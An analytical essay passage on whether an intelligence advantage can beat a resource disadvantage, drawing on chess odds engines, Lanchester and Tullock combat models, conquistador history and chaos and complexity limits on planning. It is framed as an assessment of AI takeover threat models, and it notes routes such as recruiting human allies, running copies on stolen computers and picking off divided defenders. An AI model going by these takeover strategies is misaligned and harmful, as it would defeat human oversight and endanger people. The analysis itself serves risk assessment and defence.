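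titotal had an extra queen and planned to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. In the usual scoring, a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30% lead. Once both sides have lost their knights and bishops, the lead grows to 50% (27 to 18), and Stockfish has few pieces left for setting traps.

By the same scoring, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, yet the results were very different. titotal attributes this to the rook starting shut in a corner and usually becoming useful only late in the game. Until then the forces in play are practically equal, as when an army's extra troops can't reach the front, and Stockfish has time to win material back.

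An extra piece is also worth less to a weaker player. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master (the title below grandmaster, at around 2400), about 600 to an 1800-rated player, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon give a piece away anyway. If something similar holds outside chess, AI tools would help human defenders partly by letting them make better use of the resources they have.

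### Engines trained to play a piece down

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this test, because its developers tune it for games with equal forces. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine usually called Leela, have since built versions for odds games. Their first queen-odds version was modest, performing at about 1800 on Lichess's rating scale in early 2024, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*.

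In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an early knight-odds version of Leela 7–3. The developers then retrained Leela's neural network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human players, as Marcogio9 (2024) describes in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. That December, with the same handicap and rules, Leela beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, by 9½–4½. Leela's 30% score against Navara corresponds to a rating about 150 points below his, and its 68% score against Liang to one about 130 points above his, so Leela seems to have gained very roughly 280 points in nine months.

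| Date | Human player | Missing from Leela's side | Human's time (minutes + seconds per move) | Score, human–Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 + 2 | 7–3 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 + 10 | 3–15 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 + 2 | 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 + 30 | 4½–3½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 + 2 | ½–8½ |
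| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 + 2 | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 + 2 | 4½–9½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 + 30 | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen (human lacks a knight) | 3 + 1 | 20–14 |

Caruana was then ranked second in the world. Nakamura is one of the world's best players at fast chess, and Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura was surprised to lose even with an extra rook.

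The Jerusalem event was the strictest of these tests. The players had an average rating of 2166, they competed for prize money, and the organisers could rule out cheating. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5, a performance rating of 2321. Many of the players were between 12 and 23 and probably stronger than their ratings suggested, so this figure may understate Leela's performance. Leela played at blitz speed, on home computers, with up to a dozen games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* also gives each human an accuracy score, based on how closely their moves matched Stockfish's. Nobody won with less than 97%, and some players lost with more than 90%.

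In the 2026 challenge, Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Kaufman offered 300 dollars to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86% against strong players in the first 300 games at the fastest time limits, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Xiong, an elite grandmaster, then won 20–14 after a losing first day. The next best result was 25–32, and most of the other masters scored under 30%. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) explains that Leela often played for blocked positions, where the human couldn't make progress without giving material back. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

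titotal would have little hope of repeating the 90% result against these engines, at least in fast games. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), Kaufman wrote that players below about 2300 generally can't win a blitz match even with a full extra queen. So titotal's experiment measured how much material Stockfish could do without, and a better-prepared opponent with the same pieces could do without far more.

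### Playing for mistakes

Standard chess engines do badly when they start with less material because they calculate as if the opponent will find the best reply. If every move loses against perfect play, this method gives little basis for choosing a move that a human would find confusing.

Suppose Leela can choose between a quiet move, which leaves it with a 10% chance of winning, and a trap. If the human finds the one correct reply to the trap, Leela's chance drops to 2%, but a natural-looking mistake raises it to 50%. An engine that expects perfect replies values the trap at 2% and plays the quiet move. If 40% of humans would make the mistake, though, the trap is worth

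0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21

or about twice as much as the quiet move.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) built this idea into Leela's search. Leela normally returns most often to the moves that have looked best for whichever side is to move. Joshi's version does the same until it has examined the opponent's options a set number of times. It then freezes the proportions in which it has tried the opponent's replies and keeps sampling in those proportions, even if some replies turn out to be blunders. Leela therefore looks far ahead for its own moves while assuming that its opponent looks only a little way ahead.

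Joshi compared the two methods in games without a queen against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with the standard search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard algorithm, longer searches eventually made Leela play worse, because it calculated more accurately how a perfect opponent would refute its tricks. Longer searches kept helping when Leela used search-contempt instead, and the change added about 150 points to its rating against humans online.

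Leela also avoids exchanges, whereas titotal planned to seek them. Kaufman points out that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against any opponent.

Without a rook, Leela's starting position is still almost certainly lost against perfect play. Leela wins because humans make mistakes, and a chess program would make fewer of them. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) found that programs rated about 1500 were better than people with similar ratings at turning a good position into a win. Someone with an extra rook who copied Stockfish's moves would presumably beat Leela almost every time. In chess, then, a defender with a good tool can win with only a small advantage in resources.

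### How much thinking time helps

Joel Benjamin narrowly beat the knight-odds version of Leela in the same week that Caruana lost to it by eight points, although Benjamin's rating of 2473 in January 2025 was far below Caruana's. Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). Caruana had only three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, according to Kaufman's posts in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), which also give Benjamin's result as two wins, one loss and five draws.

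Results at rook odds allow a better estimate. Top-50 grandmasters with an average rating of 2714 scored 25% in blitz games, and the Jerusalem players scored 29% with much more time, although their ratings were almost 550 points lower. In a game of 60 moves, the blitz players had 5 minutes each and the Jerusalem players had 120, or 24 times as much. In another thread, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025), Kaufman guessed that tripling a player's time is worth about 200 points. Since 24 is about 3 to the power 2.9, this comes to

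2.9 × 200 = 580 points

which is close to the 600 points that Leela's developers calculate from the results themselves. At classical speed they expect a rook to be enough for a player rated about 2400 to score 50%, and a knight for one rated about 2600.

Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that blitz results prove little because players so easily overlook something simple. The objection is fair if the question is who understands chess better. But real defenders may also have to decide quickly, which would make them more like Caruana with three minutes than Benjamin with an hour. Unlike Leela in chess, an attacker in a war or a computer network doesn't have to wait for its opponent to move, as in Hoel's StarCraft example. Defenders would gain from anything that forces a slower pace, such as a compulsory delay before an important order takes effect.

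### What odds games leave out

Chess refutes the claim that enough intelligence can overcome every disadvantage, as titotal argues against Robert Miles. The odds engines haven't changed this, since even a perfect player with only a king and pawns would lose to a competent human. But results since 2024 make it hard to be confident about where the limit lies. The developers write in the Jerusalem report that for decades everyone would have expected a master with an extra rook to win at classical speed.

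Leela's skill at odds chess also came from practice. By December 2025 its odds versions had played over a million games on Lichess, and the developers could adjust them after every loss. An AI system attempting a takeover would have no such record to learn from, and might not survive its first failure. It could practise parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers or persuading people, but nobody knows how well this would prepare it for a full attempt.

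Chess also doesn't show how much military force a given advantage in intelligence can overcome. titotal accepts that the real-world equivalent of an extra queen would have to be far more than a 30% advantage in numbers, since generals have often won while heavily outnumbered. Real conflicts also involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which probably favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, an AI that humans discovered early might face every army in the world while still depending on humans for its electricity. titotal's readers replied that a clever AI wouldn't let itself be discovered at that stage. An odds game can't test this objection, which is about when the fight starts, because both players can see the board from the first move.

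### Lanchester's laws

A simple model of battle gives a rough idea of how much skill it takes to make up for numbers. The engineer Frederick Lanchester assumed that each soldier can aim at any enemy and destroys a fixed number of them per unit of time. If *R* red soldiers have effectiveness *r* and *G* green soldiers have effectiveness *g*, then

d*R*/d*t* = −*gG*  and  d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle, so only the side with the larger term can win. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness per soldier times the square of its numbers, which is Lanchester's square law. If Red has ten times as many soldiers, Green needs more than 10² = 100 times the effectiveness per soldier to win.

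Numbers matter so much because a larger force both does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* notes that in a series of duels, most of the larger force has to wait. Strength then follows a linear law, effectiveness times numbers, and Green needs only 10 times the effectiveness. The same law covers artillery that fires blindly into an area. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a few extra soldiers can make up for poor skill under the square law but not under the linear one.

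A skilled force can sometimes choose which law applies. Suppose 100 soldiers, each 20 times as effective as an enemy, meet 1,000 enemies in one open battle. Their strength is 20 × 100² = 200,000 against 1,000² = 1,000,000, so they all die and 894 enemies survive. If they can instead fight ten groups of 100, one after another, each group costs them only 100² = 10,000 units of strength. After ten fights they have 100,000 left, and

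√(100,000/20) ≈ 71

of them are still alive. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, uses a smaller version of this calculation to explain why generals try not to divide their forces. Human defenders are already divided among thousands of organisations and nearly 200 countries, so an AI that could take them on one at a time would need far less of an advantage than one that had to fight them all together.

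Real battles fit neither law well. MacKay cites an analysis of a range of battles in which, on average, strength grew with numbers to the power 0.7. A force outnumbered ten to one would then need only about five times the effectiveness (10^0.7 ≈ 5). But the best-fitting exponent varies so much between battles that MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting any particular battle.

Intelligence isn't the same as effectiveness in combat. A genius with a rifle doesn't kill a hundred times as many people as an ordinary soldier, so an AI would first have to turn its intelligence into better weapons or tactics. It might also outnumber its opponents if it could run enough copies of itself on stolen computers, and Lanchester's square law would then favour it.

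### How decisive the contest is

In Lanchester's model the stronger side always wins. Economists often use a contest function from the work of Gordon Tullock, which leaves room for luck. If one side commits resources *x* and the other *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

*p* = *ax*^*m* / (*ax*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

Here *a* is the first side's skill relative to the other's, and *m* measures how decisive a difference in resources is. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses these two parameters, though it lets *m* differ between players. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends the basic version, with *a* and *m* both equal to 1, for problems such as cybersecurity spending, where each increase helps less than the last.

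The table shows the chance of winning for a side with a tenth of its opponent's resources.

| Decisiveness *m* | Equal skill | 10 times the skill | 100 times the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% | 97% |
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

A side with a tenth of its opponent's resources needs 10^*m* times the skill for an even chance, where *m* is the exponent on resources. This matches Lanchester's linear law when *m* is 1 and his square law when *m* is 2. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding". In a poor-rewarding contest, a side with few resources often wins by luck, and a moderate advantage in skill makes it the favourite.

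The formula applies the exponent to resources alone, then multiplies the result by skill. If skill instead makes each unit of resources go further, as when a general wastes no ammunition, it belongs inside the exponent, as (*ax*)^*m*. Ten times the skill then always balances ten times the resources, and a higher exponent increases the advantage of whichever side has more skill and resources multiplied together. With 20 times the skill and a tenth of the resources, the smaller side would win 67% of the time when *m* is 1, 80% when it is 2 and 97% when it is 5. Whether decisive contests favour the more skilled side therefore depends on how its skill affects its strength, and nobody has measured this for AI.

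The poorer side may also fight harder. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Suppose two equally skilled sides have 90 and 10 units of resources, which they can use to produce goods or to fight over everything produced. The poorer side does best to spend all 10 units on fighting, because it can gain more by seizing goods than by making them. If *m* is 1, the richer side's best reply is to spend about 22. The remaining 68 units go into production, and the poorer side gets

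10/(10 + 21.6) × 68.4 ≈ 21.6

which is more than twice what it started with. If *m* is 3, the richer side spends about 21 and the poorer side ends up with only 6.9. The paradox therefore disappears when fighting is decisive enough.

An AI system trying to take over could likewise put nearly all its resources into the attempt, while humans would still have to grow food and run hospitals. But a very small attacker would fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage. With a millionth of the resources and *m* equal to 1, the poorer side would multiply its share a thousandfold but end up with only about a thousandth of the output.

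### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In all these models, each side keeps its starting resources until the other side destroys or seizes them. In an essay on three Spanish and Portuguese conquests, Kokotajlo argues that a small force can instead win by recruiting. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec capital by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over much of the world with a tiny share of the world's resources, and with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its rivals'.

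Local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Without the allies, each Spaniard would have faced at least 80 enemies and, by the square law, would have needed to be at least 6,400 times as effective as each defender. With them, the armies may have been about equal in size. Cortés won the allies over because many cities already resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with the allies and ruled them too.

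So this case is poor evidence that a few skilled fighters can defeat a huge army, but fairly good evidence that an outsider can take control of one side in a local war. Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson when he suggests imagining a war between humans with AI advisers and other humans, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. Nothing in an odds game corresponds to this, because chess pieces can't change sides.

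Several readers thought disease explained the conquests better. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, and that it also killed Cortés's allies. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that reading history books hadn't changed his overall opinion. His answer works well for the battle for the city but less well for what came next. He allows that disease may have helped the Spanish dominate their former allies, and a decisive strategic advantage requires that step. A plague and a civil war were under way in Peru when Pizarro arrived. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo expected to find that disease had mattered there mostly by reducing the number of native troops and starting the war, but Pizarro might have achieved little against an empire that was still united.

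Afonso's campaign is the best evidence against the disease explanation, because neither plague nor civil war played a part in it, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But it is also the least like a takeover, because he wanted ports rather than whole empires. He also had better ships and more support from home than the others.

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains these successes. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons and left. He thinks the invaders' main advantage besides equipment was experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades. The local rulers had never met such an opponent, and the one Pizarro kidnapped didn't foresee it. An AI would have no experience of conquest,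 but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it. We can't test this using the conquests, because the two sides were presumably equally intelligent.

One reader asked why small groups don't take over countries this way today, and suggested that the leading powers might punish anyone who tried. No outside power protected the Aztecs or the Incas. An AI that won over one government would still have to deal with the others, unless it was already advising them too.

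## Limits on planning: chaos and computational hardness

Pizarro's plan to capture the Inca emperor depended on how people would behave on a single afternoon. A plan to take over the modern world would probably depend on events over months or years, and two branches of mathematics suggest that no amount of intelligence could work out such a plan in full. Chaos theory shows that in some systems tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin any forecast. Computational complexity theory shows that some problems take too many steps for any computer to solve, even with perfect information.

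### How errors grow

A system is chaotic if a small error in measuring its present state grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. An error that starts at δ grows to about δe^(λ*t*) after time *t*, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the system amplifies errors. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *L*, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λ*T*) equal to *L* and solving for *T* gives the prediction horizon:

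*T* = (1/λ) ln(*L*/δ)

The forecast horizon of a chaotic system grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it little. A forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable size has to reduce it to a millionth to forecast twice as far ahead.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to argue that some abilities have a ceiling that even unlimited intelligence can't raise. Jeffrey Heninger's main example is a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. Suppose the ball hits a bumper a tiny distance *b* (in centimetres) to one side of where the forecaster expected. The surface there is tilted by at least *b*/2 radians compared with the expected spot, and the ball's path turns by twice the tilt, which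 is at least *b* radians. When the ball reaches the next bumper, 5 cm away, it is at least 5*b* off course, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

If the forecaster knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is

10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² ≈ 0.024 metres

or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so the forecaster can't even tell whether the ball will hit the next one. The horizon formula gives nearly the same answer. With λ = ln 5 per bounce and a tolerable error of 1 cm, the horizon is ln(10⁸)/ln 5, or about 11.4 bounces. Someone who could measure only to 10⁻⁷ metres, a thousand times less precisely, would still get about 7 bounces. The thousandfold improvement buys

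ln(1,000)/ln 5 ≈ 4.3

more bounces, and so would the next one.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit of precision, because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to know exactly both where something is and how fast it is moving. For an 80-gram ball, quantum mechanics alone would allow far greater precision, roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But even if the ball and bumpers were smooth enough for that to matter, the prediction horizon would grow to only about 21 bounces.

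Fluids such as the atmosphere may have a stricter limit. According to the formula, a forecaster could see as far ahead as they liked if their instruments were good enough. The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes a fixed horizon that seems to hold however small the first error is. The reason is that errors spread from small swirls of air to larger ones, and they spread faster among the small ones. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from one size of swirl to the next size up, and that each step further down the scale takes only 63% as long. Then even an error that begins in an infinitely small swirl reaches the largest ones in

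5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Better instruments would find smaller and smaller errors, but each would add less time than the one before.

### Plans that chaos rules out

In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger describes a kind of story people sometimes tell about superintelligence. An AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events too complicated for humans to follow, ending with tiny factories that can kill everyone. Heninger finds the story ridiculous because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on a chaotic system that no intelligence can predict. That seems right, and it matters for defence because humans would have almost no chance of catching an AI that could win with one harmless-looking remark.

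Heninger thinks chaos also limits how well an AI could manipulate people. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and where they do, errors typically grow severalfold within a second. Even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original. An AI therefore couldn't rehearse a conversation on a simulated copy of a person and count on the same replies from the real one.

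But people manipulate each other without simulating anyone's brain. A fraudster can't predict whether a particular person will answer an email, but if one in 1,000 people does, sending a million emails will produce about 1,000 victims. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact behaviour isn't, and that a superintelligence might find patterns humans have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. So chaos probably protects one chosen person from precise, long-term control much better than it protects a population from fraud.

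### Avoiding chaos and correcting for it

Pinball players can do very well despite the calculation. An expert catches the ball on a flipper, waits for it to settle, and shoots it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. The ball seldom goes near the bumpers, so the player rarely has to predict a long series of bounces. Heninger concedes this and says an AI could beat humans at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table. A player might also get a high score by opening the machine and changing the number on the display.

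Control can also replace prediction. A player who could put the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its course after every bounce could keep it bouncing indefinitely without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead. The error would grow only to half a millimetre before the next correction. AI Impacts makes the same point about humans, who might be controllable even if nobody can predict them. The controller must be able to push on the system in the same way as the disturbances do, and to act before the errors have had time to grow. Weather is also partly controllable, for example by cloud seeding, but anyone steering it would have to adjust their methods daily.

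The same reasoning applies to long tasks. As an earlier calculation showed, an agent with a 1% chance of reaching a dead end at each step would complete only about 0.004% of tasks with 1,000 steps. If it can test its work as it goes and repair nine out of ten mistakes, the risk per step falls to 0.1%, and it completes

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of them. Software suits this approach well, since programmers can run a program at any time to see whether it works, and this may be part of the reason that Google's team of agents could build a whole operating system. An AI attempting a takeover could check some of its work in the same way, such as whether it had broken into a computer. It would find it harder to test how governments would respond to an attack, and the test might cost it the element of surprise.

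Long plans are still possible in a chaotic world, but they are harder to carry out unnoticed. An attacker must keep watching events and intervening to correct its plan, and each intervention gives someone another chance to notice it or cut off its access. Defenders can make corrections too. Someone who receives a strange instruction can phone a colleague, and a company that finds an intruder in its network can change its passwords. But an AI acting through thousands of copies could correct its course more often than its opponents, which is one way speed could make up for poor foresight.

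Critics also object that arguments from chaos would rule out ambitious plans that humans have already carried out. Ganguly (2025), for example, argues from chaos by treating the prediction horizon as a strict bound on algorithmic intelligence, alongside Gödel's theorem that no consistent system of arithmetic can prove every truth about numbers. But humans can't predict chaotic systems either, and they have still built cities and gone to the Moon. Concluding from chaos that a superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity requires assuming that humans have already found nearly everything in the world that is predictable enough to exploit. That assumption would be hard to defend without also predicting that human science and technology were about to stall.

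Barak and Edelman argued that extra intelligence gains little over long horizons. Heninger replies that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself difficult, so a more intelligent planner would still have some advantage, though a shrinking one. AI Impacts considers it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence, because humans are bad at many things that have nothing to do with chaos.

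### The weather as a test case

Weather is the best test of whether AI can extend a prediction horizon, because forecasters have decades of records and learn within days whether they were right. AI models now match or beat the best physics-based ones on many measures while using far less computing power. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its model could give an extra day of warning before a cyclone (*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026).

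An extra day of forecasting is a small gain next to the two-week limit that meteorologists usually assume, but it could be very valuable to people who have to evacuate a city. A small lead can also matter in war. In June 1944, Allied forecasters had better observations from the Atlantic than the Germans did, and they predicted a short break in the storms in time for the Normandy landings. The German commanders thought the weather too bad for an invasion, and some were away from their posts. The Allies couldn't have forecast the weather a month ahead, but they only needed to forecast slightly further ahead than the Germans could.

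The strongest challenge to the two-week limit came from Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to retrospectively forecast weather from 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which changes to the starting estimate of the atmosphere's state would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process many times. They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of the year. Ten days into the forecasts, the average error was 86% lower than without the changes, and the smallest improvement was 77%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts were useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

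Nobody can forecast this way in practice, because the method requires knowing the later weather. Much of the improvement also evidently came from cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting points to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the benefit was much smaller. Its best result was at four days, when the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the atmosphere is predictable for a month given a good enough description of it today. The changes to the starting points were about as large as the usual errors in such descriptions, which does make this more plausible.

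A November 2026 follow-up by Vonich and Hakim, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, gives a further reason for doubt. They left the starting estimate unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the later weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, nearly as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting estimate. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87%. If such different changes all produce a close fit, the fit is weak evidence of what was wrong with the original forecast. They now write that it is uncertain whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

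Some of the improvement seems to be real. In another experiment, the researchers accepted a change to the starting point only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The changes that passed this test reduced Pangu-Weather's error by 21% over ten days, compared with 14% for changes chosen without the test. But both models could share the same mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the new starting points were closer to the truth.

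*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the two-week limit applies to predicting the full state of the atmosphere, and that slow, large-scale patterns stay predictable for longer. The paper relies partly on the 30-day result, but the general idea has independent support. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), from ECMWF, the European weather centre that runs one of the world's leading forecasting systems, describes an experimental AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The model predicted a sudden warming high above the Arctic in November 2026 about 17 days in advance. ECMWF still says that most of the information in the starting estimate is lost after about two weeks. The model's forecast for Christmas week favoured temperatures about 1 °C above normal in most of Europe, which ECMWF presents as a shift in the odds rather than a precise forecast.

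### Why less detail can make a better forecast

AI weather models have also disproved an older claim about the limits of forecasting. By one estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but the current models learned from about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next, so it applied only to that method. Neural networks can instead learn general rules from days that are only partly alike, including similar events in other parts of the world.

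Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found another reason for the models' success. In a physics-based simulation, a tiny disturbance grows very quickly at first, as Palmer's account of fluids would suggest, but in the AI models it grows slowly. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of the air. The models learn the average effect of these movements on larger weather systems without following each one, so errors in the small movements cannot spread.

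They tested this on a much simpler chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained on all the variables at every time step behaved more like the real system, but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than models trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that moves forward a day at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves forward an hour at a time.

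A planner might likewise do better to ignore most details. A general can't predict where each soldier will be next week, but might predict which army will run out of fuel. But models trained on simplified data can miss rare events. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI weather models do poorly on extremes that have no precedent in their training data, and suspect that the missing detail is part of the reason. A takeover attempt would also be unprecedented, so an AI that had learned from ordinary politics and business might badly misjudge how people would respond.

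Results from simpler systems depend heavily on how precisely the forecaster knows the starting point. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simulated chaotic systems, and the best made accurate predictions for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. To see 24 of them ahead, a forecaster has to start with an error no larger than

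e^(−24) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹

of the tolerable size. A computer simulation can provide such precision, but measurements of the real world almost never do. Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?* goes further and doubts most claims of accurate forecasts beyond a single Lyapunov time. This seems too strict, since a starting error of one in a million should leave about 14 of them if the forecaster's model is otherwise perfect. A model that makes new errors at every step will fall short of that.

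Nobody can do this calculation for politics or business, because nobody knows the equations. AI Impacts thinks markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but adds that traders look for patterns and remove them by trading on them. An AI that found a reliable pattern in share prices would gradually remove it in the same way.

### Problems that take too long to solve

Even a planner with perfect information may be unable to work out what to do. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps a problem requires grows with its size, *n*. If an algorithm needs *n*² steps, a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If it needs 2^*n* steps, a problem of that size takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Adding ten to *n* multiplies the time by about a thousand, so faster computers help little. Time that grows like 2^*n* is called exponential,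 and time that grows like *n*² or any other fixed power of *n* is called polynomial.

Most hardness results concern the worst case, which is the time an algorithm needs for the hardest problem of each size. An algorithm that is very slow in the worst case may still be fast on nearly every problem people want to solve.

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no fast method can solve every position in chess played on boards of any size, without the rule that ends a game after 50 moves with no capture or pawn move. They showed how to turn any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in exponential time into a position on a large enough board, so that White can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. A fast method for solving every chess position would therefore solve all of these problems quickly, which is impossible because an older theorem shows that some of them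 need exponential time.

But the theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary board, which has a fixed size. J. M. Robson proved a similar result for checkers on boards of any size in 1984, and Schaeffer's team solved ordinary checkers 23 years later. An attacker faces particular computers and people, so a theorem about every possible case gives the defender little assurance.

Planning can be even harder when the planner can't see everything. Suppose an agent doesn't know exactly what state the world is in, its actions have uncertain results, and it has no deadline. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that it is undecidable whether such an agent has a plan with more than, for example, a 90% chance of success. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs. Roughly speaking, a longer plan might always turn out to be better,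 so there may be no point at which it is safe to stop searching.

If a plan must be completed by a deadline, a computer could in principle check every possible plan, but the number of plans is often enormous. An agent with ten options at each of 20 steps, which learns nothing along the way, has 10²⁰ sequences to compare. So no AI could have a method that finds the best plan in every situation. It could still find a good plan for the situation it was actually in, without proving that the plan was the best one.

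### Branwen's reply

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen answers arguments from computational hardness partly by arguing that good approximations are usually enough. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Nobody knows an algorithm that always finds it in polynomial time, and most experts believe none exists. Yet programs have found a route through 1.9 million towns and cities around the world that is at most about 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one.

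For some problems, though, even a close approximation is hard to guarantee. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible while watching every street from at least one end. A simple method is to pick an unwatched street, put cameras at both ends, and repeat until every street is watched. The chosen streets share no junctions, so any solution needs at least one camera for each, and this method uses at most twice the minimum. Complexity theorists suspected for years that no polynomial-time method could guarantee a noticeably better result. One reason was that the unique games conjecture implies this if P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

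In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, including an AI-generated proof of the unique games conjecture. In *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow suggests that the results brought more progress in theoretical computer science in 24 hours than the previous three decades had. The proof places real limits on Branwen's first reply, but they are again limits on what can be guaranteed in the worst case. A planner with an ordinary street map can often find the best arrangement of cameras, or one close to it.

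Branwen also replies that the AI's opponent faces the same limits. If neither side can find the perfect plan, the side with the better plan may win. Suppose each extra move of lookahead in a game doubles the work. A player with 1,000 times as much computing power can then look only about ten moves further ahead, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But a chess player who sees 13 moves ahead will nearly always beat one who sees three.

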